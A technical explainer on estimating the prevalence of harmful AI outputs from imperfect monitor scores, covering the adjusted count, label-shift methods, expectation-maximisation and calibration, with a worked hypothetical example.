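# Estimating how often a deployed AI model produces harmful outputs when the monitor's scores depend on the type of prompt

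## What is measured and what the monitor reports

The prevalence of harmful outputs is the share of a deployed AI model's answers that are harmful. A developer may use it to see whether a new safeguard works, and an outside auditor may use it to check the developer's claims. Neither can pay people to read all the answers, so an automatic monitor usually scores each one and human reviewers check a small sample. The monitor makes mistakes, and its error rates may differ between kinds of request, so developers and auditors have to estimate the prevalence from imperfect scores.

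The share of outputs that are harmful is usually small. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found many cases in which a "safe" model seldom produces harmful outputs but would still produce some at the scale of a real deployment. The paper also lists its automatic judge, another language model, as a possible source of error in its estimates. When harm is rare, a judge error rate that would hardly matter in other settings can be larger than the share of harmful outputs.

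### The unit, the denominator and the definition of harm

The unit of measurement is one output, meaning a prompt together with the model's response to it. The unit includes the prompt because the same response can be fine for one person and dangerous for another. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues use nearly the same unit in the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They use automatic graders to label only the final assistant turn of each conversation, and they report rates per 100,000 turns.

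From here on, the denominator is always outputs. Counting conversations or users instead would change the rate a good deal. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. (These are signs of distress in conversations, not harmful outputs, but the arithmetic is the same.) The share of users is higher because someone who sends a hundred messages is counted even if only one of them shows such signs. No fixed factor converts one rate into the other, because the ratio depends on how such messages are spread across users.

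The measured rate also depends on what counts as harmful. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026), a commissioned test of a commercial text-safety service on synthetic messages, labels each message by whether a moderator on a consumer or youth platform should hear about it. Under that rule, a victim's account of a scam counts as harmful if the scam is still going on and harmless if it is over. A reader could reasonably label both accounts harmless and get a lower rate from the same messages, so *SITO* reports the disclosures separately to let such a reader recalculate the rate.

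The definition must also stay the same for two measurements to be comparable. OpenAI warns that its written definitions change over time, so later figures may not be directly comparable with earlier ones. Even when the wording is fixed, raters can disagree about how to apply it. The clinicians who rated model responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. The calculations below treat a trusted human label as the truth, which is a significant simplification.

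With those choices made, prevalence is the true share of outputs in a stated body of traffic that are harmful under a stated definition. Williams and colleagues, for example, excluded business accounts, traffic through the programming interface and conversations with file attachments, among other things, and they note that their rates best represent the remaining traffic.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

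A monitor is an automatic classifier, or a language model acting as a judge, that scores each output for harmfulness. A higher score means that harm is more likely, but the score need not equal the probability of harm. In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) used a ready-made classifier to estimate the share of toxic comments on social media. They caution against assuming that 80% of items scoring 0.8 are truly positive.

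The operator picks a threshold, and the monitor flags every output whose score passes it. The flag rate is the share of outputs that the monitor flags. The equivalent for a medical test is the share of people who test positive, which epidemiologists call the "apparent prevalence" (Habibzadeh, Habibzadeh and Yadollahie, 2022, *The apparent prevalence, the true prevalence*).

At a given threshold, two numbers describe how the monitor errs:

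- The true-positive rate is the share of harmful outputs that the monitor flags. Medical writers call it sensitivity, and machine-learning writers often call it recall.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that the monitor flags. It equals one minus what medical writers call specificity.

Lowering the threshold never lowers the share of harmful outputs flagged or the share of harmless outputs flagged. The first share minus the second, written J, measures how well the monitor separates harmful from harmless outputs at that threshold. A perfect monitor has a J of 1. When J is 0, the monitor flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often, so the overall share it flags carries no information about the prevalence of harmful outputs. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) make this point about medical tests in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*.

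Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, and it depends heavily on how common harm is. In Tuzhykov's test, a detector for social engineering flagged 92.5% of the harmful English messages and 4.3% of the harmless ones. About half the test messages were harmful, and precision was 95.7%. If only 1% of messages were harmful, the same two rates would give a precision of about 18%. Tuzhykov reports a more cautious figure, 8.3%, which allows for sampling error in both rates.

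### A running example

A prompt type is a category of request that an operator can assign to every output. For example, a model's traffic might consist of ordinary chat and security questions, such as how a known exploit works or whether a script is malware. In this example, harmful answers are more common among the security questions, and so are false alarms, perhaps because a harmless answer about malware shares much of its vocabulary with a harmful one. The figures are hypothetical, and the counts are per million outputs.

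| | Ordinary chat | Security questions | All traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of traffic | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Harm rate | 0.05% | 1% | 0.145% |
| True-positive rate | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.831 |
| False-positive rate | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.0039 |
| Harmful outputs | 450 | 1,000 | 1,450 |
| Harmful and flagged | 405 | 800 | 1,205 |
| Harmless but flagged | 900 | 2,970 | 3,870 |
| Flag rate | 0.145% | 3.77% | 0.507% |
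| Precision | 31% | 21% | 24% |

The true prevalence is the average of the two harm rates, weighted by traffic:

0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00145, or 0.145%.

The flag rate adds up the correct and the false flags within each type and then weights the types in the same way:

0.9 × (0.0005 × 0.90 + 0.9995 × 0.001) + 0.1 × (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.03) = 0.00507, or 0.507%.

(The flag rate within ordinary chat also comes to 0.145%. That is a coincidence.)

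So the flag rate is three and a half times the prevalence, and about 76% of the flags are false, even though the monitor is wrong on only 0.4% of outputs. In a million outputs, it raises 3,870 false flags and misses 245 harmful outputs, for a total of 4,115 mistakes. Most flags are false because harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones by almost 700 to one, so the tiny fraction of harmless outputs that the monitor flags is still more than all the harmful outputs together. OpenAI makes the same point with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may pick out more healthy people than sick ones.

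Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. A monitor that never flagged anything would be useless, yet it would make only 1,450 mistakes in a million, fewer than the monitor in the table.

### Why a flag rate is not a prevalence

If the developer fixed the model so that it never produced a harmful output, the monitor would still flag 0.1% of ordinary chat and 3% of security questions. These false positives would total 3,900 per million outputs, a flag rate of 0.39%.

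A smaller improvement would barely change the flag rate. If the harm rate halved for both types of prompt, the prevalence would fall from 0.145% to 0.0725%, but the flag rate would fall only from 0.507% to 0.449%, a drop of about 11%. Someone who watched only the flag rate would conclude that the fix had done little.

When harm is rare, the flag rate tends to be too high, but not always. Habibzadeh and colleagues describe an antibody survey in Andorra in which 9.7% of people tested positive. In a small validation study, the test had missed about 8% of true cases and raised no false alarms, so the corrected figure was higher, at 10.5%. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants in an East African health study (5.3%) tested positive for HIV, and correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%. The standard error was 3.7 percentage points, so the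 true prevalence remains very uncertain even after the correction.

*Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence. It also gave a correction that requires only that frequency and the test's false positive and false negative rates.

### Counting as a task of its own

A better classifier helps correct a bad count, and a perfect one would count perfectly, but a classifier that makes fewer mistakes can still give a worse count. *Learning to Quantify* (Esuli, Fabris and colleagues, 2023), a textbook on the subject, compares two classifiers on the same data. The first makes 10 false positives and 10 false negatives, which cancel, so its count is exactly right. The second makes 8 false positives and 10 false negatives, so it is the better classifier, but its count is too low by 2.

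In machine learning, estimating a class's share is called quantification, a name Esuli and colleagues credit to Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*. Forman had in mind questions such as how many news articles each month are about terrorism, where only the total matters. Epidemiologists usually call the task prevalence estimation, and they have been correcting counts from imperfect tests since at least the 1960s. Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, treat the two names as synonyms. González, Castaño and colleagues (2016), in *A Review on Quantification Learning*, blame the subject's obscurity on a mistaken belief that it is trivial because one can just classify everything and count the positives.

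Forman tested that approach and found that a classifier that scored nearly 90% on a standard accuracy measure still gave a poor count whenever the share of positives in new data differed from the share in its training data. In the running example, there are 3,870 false alarms and 245 misses. Raising the threshold could make these errors cancel, but Forman objects that the threshold at which they cancel depends on how common the positives are, so one would already have to know the prevalence to find it.

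### From flags to score distributions

Flagging also discards information, since an output that barely passes the threshold counts the same as one with the highest possible score. To use the whole score, an analyst needs to know how scores relate to harm. This requires a labelled set, which consists of the outputs that have both a monitor score and a trusted human label.

One way to describe the relation is with the class score distributions, meaning the distribution of scores among harmful outputs and the distribution among harmless ones. The true-positive rate is the fraction of the harmful distribution that lies past the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the fraction of the harmless distribution that lies past it.

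The calibration curve instead gives, for each score, the share of outputs that are harmful. Wu and Resnick show that the calibration curve and the overall distribution of scores together determine the joint distribution of scores and harmfulness, as do the class score distributions and the prevalence of harmful outputs.

In the running example, the monitor uses the same threshold for all prompts, but it flags 90% of harmful outputs in ordinary chat and 80% in security questions, and its false-positive rate is thirty times higher on security questions. The class score distributions must therefore differ between the two types. An operator who ignored prompt types would use the rates in the last column of the table, a true-positive rate of 0.831 and a false-positive rate of 0.0039. Neither rate is correct for either type, and the false-positive rate is almost four times too high for ordinary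 chat and nearly eight times too low for security questions.

The two types of prompt have different score distributions, and it isn't obvious whether this matters for the estimate. The operator wants one number for all the traffic, so average error rates may be enough. Or averaging may throw the estimate off by an amount that nobody would notice from the totals alone.

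## Correcting the flag rate for the monitor's errors

We can calculate the prevalence of harmful outputs from the flag rate if we know how often the monitor flags harmful outputs and how often it flags harmless ones. In the running example, this calculation gives the right answer even with error rates averaged over both types of prompt.

### The derivation

Write π for the prevalence, p for the flag rate, r for the true-positive rate and f for the false-positive rate. Every flag lands on either a harmful output or a harmless one. Harmful outputs are a share π of the traffic and the monitor flags a fraction r of them, which adds πr to the flag rate. Harmless outputs are the remaining 1 − π, and the monitor flags a fraction f of those:

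p = πr + (1 − π)f

Collecting the terms in π gives

p = f + π(r − f)

and solving for π gives the adjusted count:

π = (p − f) / (r − f)

The denominator is J. The middle line shows that the flag rate would be f if there were no harm, and that each percentage point of prevalence adds J percentage points to it. The correction subtracts f and divides the result by J. Epidemiologists usually write the formula in terms of specificity, which is 1 − f, as (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

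When J is 0, the formula divides by zero and gives no answer. If the monitor flags harmless outputs more often than harmful ones, J is negative, but Forman points out that the same formula still works. (Rogan and Gladen argued that such a procedure does not deserve the name "test", according to Edwards and colleagues.)

The equation also implies that the raw flag rate exceeds the prevalence whenever false alarms outnumber misses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that this happens whenever the prevalence is below f / (f + 1 − r). For the monitor in the running example, that threshold is about 2.2%, which is about fifteen times the true prevalence.

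### Why the pooled correction works in the running example

Suppose the operator ignores prompt types and measures the monitor's error rates on a random sample of the same traffic, large enough for sampling error not to matter. The rates come out at their pooled values, r = 0.831 and f = 0.003875. The flag rate, to one more digit than before, is 0.5075%. The pooled estimate is then

(0.005075 − 0.003875) / (0.831 − 0.003875) = 0.00145, or 0.145%.

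This is the true prevalence, even though neither pooled rate is right for either type of prompt. The equation uses only the total number of flags, so it holds for any body of traffic as long as r and f are the overall fractions for that traffic. The pooled r is the average of 0.90 and 0.80, weighted by the number of harmful outputs in each type of traffic (450 in ordinary chat and 1,000 in security questions, per million outputs). The pooled f is the average of 0.001 and 0.03, weighted by the number of harmless outputs (about 900,000 and 99,000). A large random sample of the traffic reflects both sets of weights without any adjustment.

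A monitor that scores prompt types differently does not by itself bias the pooled estimate. The estimate can be biased when the labelled set and the traffic contain prompt types in different proportions.

### From screening tests to language-model judges

Rogan and Gladen published the correction for medical screening. Forman later derived it for text classifiers and named it the adjusted count. *Semi-Automated Estimation of Weighted Rates* notes that other authors had derived it earlier.

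Forman had no separate validation study, so he estimated the classifier's error rates by cross-validation, repeatedly training it on most of the labelled examples and testing it on the rest. He tested the method on 21 text-classification tasks. When 20% of the test documents were positive, the adjusted count converged on 20% as the number of positive training examples rose to 200. The plain count of flags did not converge, however much training data he added. With only ten positive training examples, which may be all that a developer looking for rare harmful outputs has, the adjusted count also did badly and came out too low.

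Lee and colleagues applied the correction to language-model judges. Their judge marks answers as correct or incorrect, so "correct" replaces "harmful" in the formula, which then estimates a model's accuracy. They estimate r and f from a labelled set, substitute them into the formula, and compute a confidence interval that accounts for sampling error in both the labelled set and the judged items.

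Their main simulation uses a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers but also 30% of incorrect ones. They gave it 1,000 test items and 200 labelled items (100 correct and 100 incorrect), varied the true accuracy from 0 to 100% in five-point steps, and repeated each setting 10,000 times. The raw score was too high whenever the true accuracy was below 75%. At a true accuracy of 5%, the judge accepts 33% of answers on average. The corrected score followed the true accuracy closely over the whole range.

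That is good evidence that the method works for ordinary accuracy figures, but weaker evidence that it works for rare harm. The lowest accuracy above zero was 5%, more than thirty times the prevalence in the running example. Even at 5%, the variance formula in Lee and colleagues implies a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points for a single estimate, so roughly a quarter of the estimates would be negative before truncation. The 100 labelled positives are also hard to collect when harm is rare. At a prevalence of 0.145%, an operator labelling at random would have to review about 69,000 outputs to find 100 harmful ones.

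The same paper also tests the correction on real judgments from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. The goal was to estimate each model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which people preferred its answer, from GPT-4.1-mini's judgments of the same pairs of answers. Each of 100 repetitions used a random 10% of the pairs to estimate the judge's error rates and the other 90% to test the correction. The raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. Three other judges gave similar results. The true win rates ranged from 21% to 85%, so this test doesn't show how well the correction works for rare events either.

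### When the prevalence has changed since labelling

In the Chatbot Arena test, the labelled pairs and the test pairs came from the same pool. Developers often have only older labels, collected when the model was more or less harmful than it is now. The adjusted count has an advantage here because r and f each describe a single class, so the labelled set doesn't need to contain the same proportion of harmful outputs as the traffic.

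Lee and colleagues compared the adjusted count with three other methods that also use labels. The first takes the share of positives in the labelled set and ignores the judge. The second, the difference estimator, measures the gap between the judge's score and the true share in the labelled set, then subtracts that gap from the judge's score on the test set. Prediction-powered inference, a popular family of methods for combining human and machine labels, uses this estimator. The third, conditional calibration, assumes that the share of true positives among flagged items, and among unflagged ones, is the same in the test set as in the labelled set. They held the true accuracy of the test set at 50% and varied that of the labelled set from 25% to 75%. Whenever the two accuracies differed, all three of the other methods were biased, while the adjusted count was not.

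The running example shows how large the differences can be. Suppose the operator labels a very large random sample, and afterwards a new safeguard halves the harm rate in both types of prompt, which as before lowers the prevalence to 0.0725% and the flag rate to 0.449%. Using the old labels with the new flag rate, the four methods would give these estimates:

| Method | What it carries over from the old labels | New estimate |
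| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled set only | the prevalence | 0.145% |
| Conditional calibration | the harmful share of flagged and of unflagged outputs | 0.131% |
| Difference estimator | the gap between flag rate and prevalence | 0.086% |
| Adjusted count | the true-positive and false-positive rates | 0.074% |

Someone using conditional calibration would conclude that the safeguard had very little effect, because they cannot tell from the old labels that the share of flagged outputs that are actually harmful has fallen from 24% to about 13%.

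The adjusted count is also slightly off, at 0.074% instead of 0.0725%. When security questions produce fewer harmful answers, they produce more harmless ones, and the monitor raises false alarms on those unusually often. The pooled false-positive rate therefore rises from 0.3875% to 0.3888%. The resulting error is small here, but it arises because the correction depends on that rate staying constant.

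The correction assumes that the monitor flags the same fraction of harmful outputs, and the same fraction of harmless outputs, in the labelled set as in the traffic. Lee and colleagues justify this by the common practice of using the same judge with the same instructions on both datasets. That practice doesn't guarantee equal error rates. The monitor in the running example never changes, but its pooled error rates still depend on which prompts are in the dataset. They acknowledge in their limitations that response length, style or prompt type could break the assumption. Their simulation confirms that the algebra is right and that the competing methods fail when only the prevalence changes. It can't show whether real judges keep the same error rates from one dataset to another, because they generated both datasets with the same error rates.

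Forman explicitly made the same restriction. He considered changes in the proportions of positives and negatives, but not changes in the characteristics of either class. Epidemiologists state it as a requirement for the validation study. Flor, Weiß and colleagues write in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (2020) that the people or samples used to validate a test must be representative of those it will be applied to.

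### What goes wrong when harm is rare

Even if the assumption holds, the correction subtracts one small number from another. In the running example, the flag rate is 0.5075% and the false-positive rate is 0.3875%, so the whole estimate comes from a difference of 0.12 percentage points.

An error in f changes that gap by the same amount, and the formula then divides the gap by J. According to the derivatives in Lee and colleagues, a small error in f moves the estimate in the opposite direction by (1 − π)/J times the error, while a small error in r moves it by only π/J times the error. In the running example, these multipliers are 1.2 and 0.0018. If the operator believed that r was 0.731 instead of 0.831, the estimate would rise from 0.145% to only 0.165%. If the operator overestimated f by 0.12 percentage points, the estimate would fall to zero.

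The running example's monitor has a J of 0.83, so dividing by J increases errors only slightly. With a J of 0.2, errors in the flag rate and in f would be multiplied by about five. The formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the variance grows with the square of that factor.

To see how much the estimate can vary, suppose that the operator has labelled 1,000 harmless outputs, and happens to know r and the flag rate exactly. On average, the monitor flags about four of the 1,000. The actual number depends on the luck of the draw:

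| False alarms among 1,000 harmless outputs | Chance | Corrected estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2% | 0.61% |
| 1 | 8% | 0.49% |
| 2 | 16% | 0.37% |
| 3 | 20% | 0.25% |
| 4 | 19% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 15% | 0.01% |
| 6 or more | 20% | negative |

One extra false alarm in a thousand changes the estimate by 0.12 percentage points, which is most of the true prevalence. An operator could carefully label a thousand outputs and still report an estimate anywhere from zero to four times the true prevalence.

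The HIV example from Edwards and colleagues has the same weakness. The validation study behind the false-positive rate included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. If none had tested positive, the corrected estimate would have been 5.7% instead of 2.4%, and if two had, it would have been about −1%. About four-fifths of the variance in the published estimate comes from the false-positive rate.

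#### Negative estimates

If J is positive, the estimate is negative whenever the flag rate is lower than the assumed false-positive rate. Forman sets such estimates to zero, the lowest possible prevalence, and so does the code that Lee and colleagues provide. This clipping raises the negative estimates and leaves the others unchanged, so it pushes the average up. In the table above, the clipped estimates average about 0.19%, compared with a true prevalence of 0.145%. A developer who publishes a clipped zero may also seem to have found no harm, when the data were too noisy to tell.

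Flor and colleagues simulated about a million validation studies and surveys, and 4% of the corrected estimates fell below 0 or above 1. They warn against applying that percentage to real studies. It is probably far too low for rare harm, because they drew the true prevalence evenly from 0 to 100%. They prefer a Bayesian estimate, which starts from a probability distribution over possible prevalences and so always stays between 0 and 1. It was slightly more accurate than the corrected estimate overall and clearly better in the cases that needed clipping. But their starting distribution also treated every prevalence as equally likely, which exactly matched how they had generated the data. A developer who expects a prevalence well below 1% would need a different starting distribution, and with few labels that choice could change the estimate a lot.

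#### When the correction makes the estimate worse

The raw flag rate in the running example is too high by 0.36 points, but it hardly varies from one large sample to the next. The corrected estimate is right on average but varies a lot. Mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth, accounts for both kinds of error. With r known and no clipping, the corrected estimate has a larger mean squared error than the raw flag rate if the operator has fewer than about 430 labelled harmless outputs. *A decision criterion for the application of the Rogan-Gladen estimator* (Greiner, 2003) addresses when to apply the correction in prevalence studies in veterinary epidemiology.

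Lee and colleagues found something similar on Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The raw win rates put all six models in the right order in 86% of the random splits, compared with 46% for the corrected win rates. The raw ranking was already nearly right, and because the error rates were estimated from a tenth of the pairs, the correction added more noise than it removed bias. When they estimated the error rates from 40% of the pairs, the correction helped. The corrected win rates then gave the right order in 75% of the splits, compared with 61% for the raw ones.

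More labels also help in the running example, but slowly. If the operator labels 200 outputs at random, there is about a 75% chance that none of them is harmful, in which case r can't be estimated. Ten thousand random labels would include about 14 or 15 harmful outputs, and the adjusted count would have a standard error of about 0.08 percentage points. Estimating the rate directly from the share of harmful outputs among those labels would give a standard error of about 0.04 points. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference also has a lower variance than the adjusted count when the labels are a random sample of the traffic.

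The adjusted count is a poor way to use fresh random labels when prevalence is low. It is more useful when the operator has error rates from an earlier period, or from a labelled set chosen to include many harmful examples, because neither source directly gives the current prevalence.

#### Error rates from the wrong traffic

A negative estimate can also mean that the error rates don't apply to the traffic. Flor and colleagues mention a survey of *Helicobacter pylori* infection in Australia that reported only uncorrected figures. Correcting for the test's errors would have made the estimates for two age groups negative. In such cases, Flor and colleagues suggest checking whether the error rates are reliable and relevant before making the correction.

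The check works because the data limit what the error rates can be. Sampling error aside, if a monitor does better than chance, its overall false-positive rate cannot exceed its flag rate in the same traffic, so f is at most 0.5075% in the running example. An operator who knows r but not f can still conclude that the prevalence is at most p/r, or 0.61%.

Suppose an operator validated the monitor only on security questions, where r is 0.80 and f is 0.03, and applied those rates to all the traffic. The corrected prevalence would be −3.2%, which is impossible. If the operator had validated it only on ordinary chat, where r is 0.90 and f is 0.001, the corrected prevalence would be 0.45%. That is three times the true prevalence, but the operator could not tell from the estimate alone that it was wrong.

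## Estimating the harmful share from the whole score distribution

An estimate of prevalence is less noisy when it uses every score instead of only the flags, because some scores separate harmful outputs from harmless ones much better than others.

Suppose that the monitor in the running example gives its very highest scores to half of all harmful outputs, but to only 0.02% of harmless ones. The flags then split into a top band and a lower band. (This split is as hypothetical as the rest of the example, and the figures pool both types of prompt.)

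| Score band | Share of harmful outputs | Share of harmless outputs | Share of all traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, top band | 50.0% | 0.0200% | 0.0925% |
| Flagged, lower band | 33.1% | 0.3676% | 0.4150% |
| Not flagged | 16.9% | 99.6124% | 99.4925% |

About 78% of the outputs in the top band are harmful, compared with 12% in the lower band.

### The mixture equation

Write m(s) for the share of all traffic that has score s, h₁(s) for the share of harmful outputs with that score, and h₀(s) for the share of harmless ones. (If the score is continuous, these are densities.) Every output is either harmful or harmless, so

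m(s) = π h₁(s) + (1 − π) h₀(s).

This is the equation behind the adjusted count, applied to each score instead of once to the flags. For the top band, it is 0.0925% = π × 50% + (1 − π) × 0.02%, which gives π = 0.145%. The other two rows give the same value. With real data, the rows give different values because of sampling error, and the methods below differ mainly in how much weight they give each row.

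Using all three score bands instead of flags alone can make the estimate much more precise. In an audit of 100,000 outputs, with the columns for harmful and harmless outputs known exactly, the adjusted count, which uses only flags, has a standard error of 0.027 percentage points. The best possible use of all three bands reduces this to 0.018 percentage points. An auditor using only flags would need more than twice as many outputs to match that.

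Using the whole score distribution requires a stronger assumption than using only the two error rates. The score distributions for harmful and harmless outputs must each be the same in the traffic as in the labelled set, and only the prevalence of harmful outputs may differ. Statisticians call this kind of change prior shift, or label shift. Whether it fairly describes a given deployment must be tested separately.

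### What the scores can and cannot determine

If an analyst knows both h₁ and h₀, and the two distributions differ, the mixture equation has only one solution. Suppose two different prevalences, π and π′, both fitted the traffic. Subtracting one equation from the other gives (π − π′)(h₁(s) − h₀(s)) = 0 at every score, so h₁ and h₀ would have to be identical. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proves the general version for any number of classes: the class shares have a unique solution when no class's distribution is a weighted combination of the others. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when it has a unique solution in this sense.

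For two classes this is a weak requirement. A monitor may have a J of 0 at one threshold even though its score distributions for harmful and harmless outputs differ. The adjusted count then fails at that threshold, but estimating from the full distribution still works.

Developers often know much more about harmless outputs than about harmful ones. If they know only h₀, they can still get a lower bound. The harmful part of the traffic, π h₁(s), can't be negative, so (1 − π) h₀(s) can't exceed m(s) at any score. Therefore

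π ≥ 1 − (the smallest value of m(s) / h₀(s)).

In the running example, the ratio is smallest among the unflagged outputs, at 99.4925 / 99.6124, so the prevalence is at least 0.120%. This bound is below the true prevalence of 0.145% because some harmful outputs are unflagged. If harmful outputs never received scores in some range, the bound would equal the true prevalence. There is no useful upper bound, because h₁ is unknown and could be identical to the score distribution of all traffic, in which case every output would be harmful.

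An analyst who knows neither distribution cannot estimate prevalence from the scores alone. They can assume shapes, such as two bell curves, and fit them to the unlabelled scores, but the estimate then depends on the assumed shapes. The fitted curves may not even correspond to harmful and harmless outputs. In the running example, if security questions tend to score higher, a two-curve fit could easily separate the prompt types instead and put 10% of outputs in the "high" group.

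### Matching histograms

The most direct way to solve the mixture equation is to try many values of π and keep the one that fits best. González and colleagues describe a popular version that measures the fit by the Hellinger distance, a measure of how different two distributions are. Its inputs are the scores of the labelled outputs, divided into harmful and harmless, and the scores of the unlabelled traffic. The analyst sorts all three sets of scores into the same bins. For each candidate π, the analyst then mixes the two labelled histograms in the proportions π and 1 − π, and computes

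distance = √( Σ (√mixture share − √traffic share)² ),

where the sum runs over the bins. The estimate is the π with the smallest distance. The method assumes prior shift, and it doesn't need the scores to be probabilities.

Forman's mixture model works on the same principle but compares cumulative distributions, which avoids choosing bins. The number of bins can affect the estimate, so one common recipe repeats the search with 10, 20 and so on up to 110 bins and takes the median of the eleven estimates. *Kernel Density Estimation for Multiclass Quantification* (2024) replaces the histograms with smooth curves. Its methods beat the earlier histogram methods in tests with several classes and were competitive in tests with two classes, but the analyst has to choose how much to smooth. That choice looks risky when harm is rare, because harmless outputs are so numerous that smoothing even a small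 fraction of them into the top scores could swamp the harmful ones.

When harm is rare, the search steps must be much smaller than the prevalence. With the three bands, the distance is 0.017 at π = 0, zero at the true prevalence of 0.145%, and 0.046 at π = 1%, so a search in steps of one percentage point would estimate the prevalence as zero. At π = 0, about 95% of the squared distance comes from the top band, which holds less than a thousandth of the traffic.

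### Maximum likelihood and expectation-maximisation

Maximum likelihood picks the π that makes the observed scores most probable, by maximising the sum of log(π h₁(s) + (1 − π) h₀(s)) over all outputs in the traffic. Garg and colleagues show that, with unlimited traffic, this is also distribution matching, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence in place of the Hellinger distance.

The usual way to find the maximum comes from Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. They had in mind a classifier trained on, say, equal numbers of sick and healthy people, which doctors then use in a population where the disease is much rarer. Their procedure is a case of expectation-maximisation, a general technique for problems with missing data. (The missing data here are the labels.) It never needs h₁ and h₀ separately. Its inputs are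 the harmful share of the labelled set, written π₀, and for each output in the traffic a probability of harm c that is correct for a population like the labelled set. It then goes as follows:

1. Start with a guess for π. Saerens and colleagues start from π₀.
2. Convert each output's probability from the old prevalence to the guessed one. The new probability is (π/π₀)c divided by (π/π₀)c + ((1 − π)/(1 − π₀))(1 − c).
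3. Average the new probabilities over all the traffic. The average is the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

The procedure is easiest to follow if the score takes only two values, flagged and not flagged. In the running example, start with a guess of π = 1%. If 1% of outputs were harmful, the probability that a flagged output is harmful would be

0.01 × 0.831 / (0.01 × 0.831 + 0.99 × 0.003876) = 0.684,

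and the probability that an unflagged output is harmful would be

0.01 × 0.169 / (0.01 × 0.169 + 0.99 × 0.9961) = 0.0017.

Flagged outputs make up 0.5075% of the traffic, so the average is

0.005075 × 0.684 + 0.994925 × 0.0017 = 0.0052, or 0.52%.

The guess falls because a prevalence of 1% would have produced a flag rate of 1.2%, more than twice the observed rate. The next three steps give 0.36%, 0.28% and 0.24%, and the estimate settles at 0.145% after about thirty steps. This equals the adjusted count, because with a two-valued score the guess stops changing only when the flag rate it implies equals the observed rate. If the observed flag rate is below the assumed false-positive rate, the guesses shrink towards zero, so the procedure still has the problem of clipped estimates.

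Saerens and colleagues found that five iterations were always enough in their main simulation, where the rarer class made up at least 10% of the data. In the running example, stopping after five would give an estimate of 0.21%, nearly 1.5 times the true prevalence.

They also warned that the procedure might get stuck at a local maximum. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) later proved in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that this can't happen. Each output adds the logarithm of a linear function of π to the log-likelihood. These terms are concave, so their sum is also concave and has no local maximum lower than its global maximum.

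#### How much the extra detail helps in practice

In tests by Saerens and colleagues, expectation-maximisation was usually more accurate than the matrix version of the adjusted count. In their main simulation, a neural network learned from 500 examples of each class and then scored test sets of 1,000. When the true share was 10%, expectation-maximisation estimated 14.7% on average, and the adjusted count estimated 18.1%. On three medical datasets with a true share of 20%, expectation-maximisation was closer for diabetes (24.8% against 31.3%) and breast cancer (18.0% against 26.2%), but further off for liver disorders (24.6% against 21.5%). In the simulation, both methods were biased towards the 50% share in the training data, and a bias of several percentage points would make an estimate useless when the prevalence is 0.145%.

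Garg and colleagues found that maximum likelihood with calibrated probabilities beat the adjusted-count approach at every size of shift on simulated data and two standard image collections, with a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower. To find the source of this advantage, they gave maximum likelihood only the information in the error rates. It then did no better than the adjusted count, so the improvement came from the finer scores rather than the fitting method. In another simulation, which used exact probabilities, adding bins steadily reduced the error. They caution that with a labelled set of fixed size, more bins could lead to overfitting.

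### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

Expectation-maximisation treats the monitor's scores as probabilities, so its accuracy depends heavily on whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of harm, especially when the labelled set contains a far larger share of harmful outputs than the traffic does. Histogram matching and the adjusted count don't require this because they use labels to measure how harmful and harmless outputs score.

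Suppose the labelled set for the running example is half harmful and half harmless. In that set, 99.5% of flagged outputs are harmful, and so are 14.5% of unflagged ones. If the monitor attaches these two probabilities to its outputs, expectation-maximisation gives the right answer. The table shows what happens if it attaches a slightly different probability to the flagged ones:

| Probability attached to a flagged output | False-positive rate this implies | Estimated prevalence |
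| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 0.84% | 0 |
| 99.5% (correct) | 0.39% | 0.145% |
| 99.9% | 0.08% | 0.51% |

An error of half a percentage point is enough to wipe out the estimate. The three probabilities are close, but the procedure uses the odds, which are about 99, 214 and 999 to one. A standard calibration check on the balanced set would probably miss the difference.

In an example with two bell curves, Garg and colleagues show that the estimate's error is proportional to the miscalibration and to the distance between the true share and the labelled set's 50%. That distance is close to its maximum when a developer's labelled set is balanced and harm is rare.

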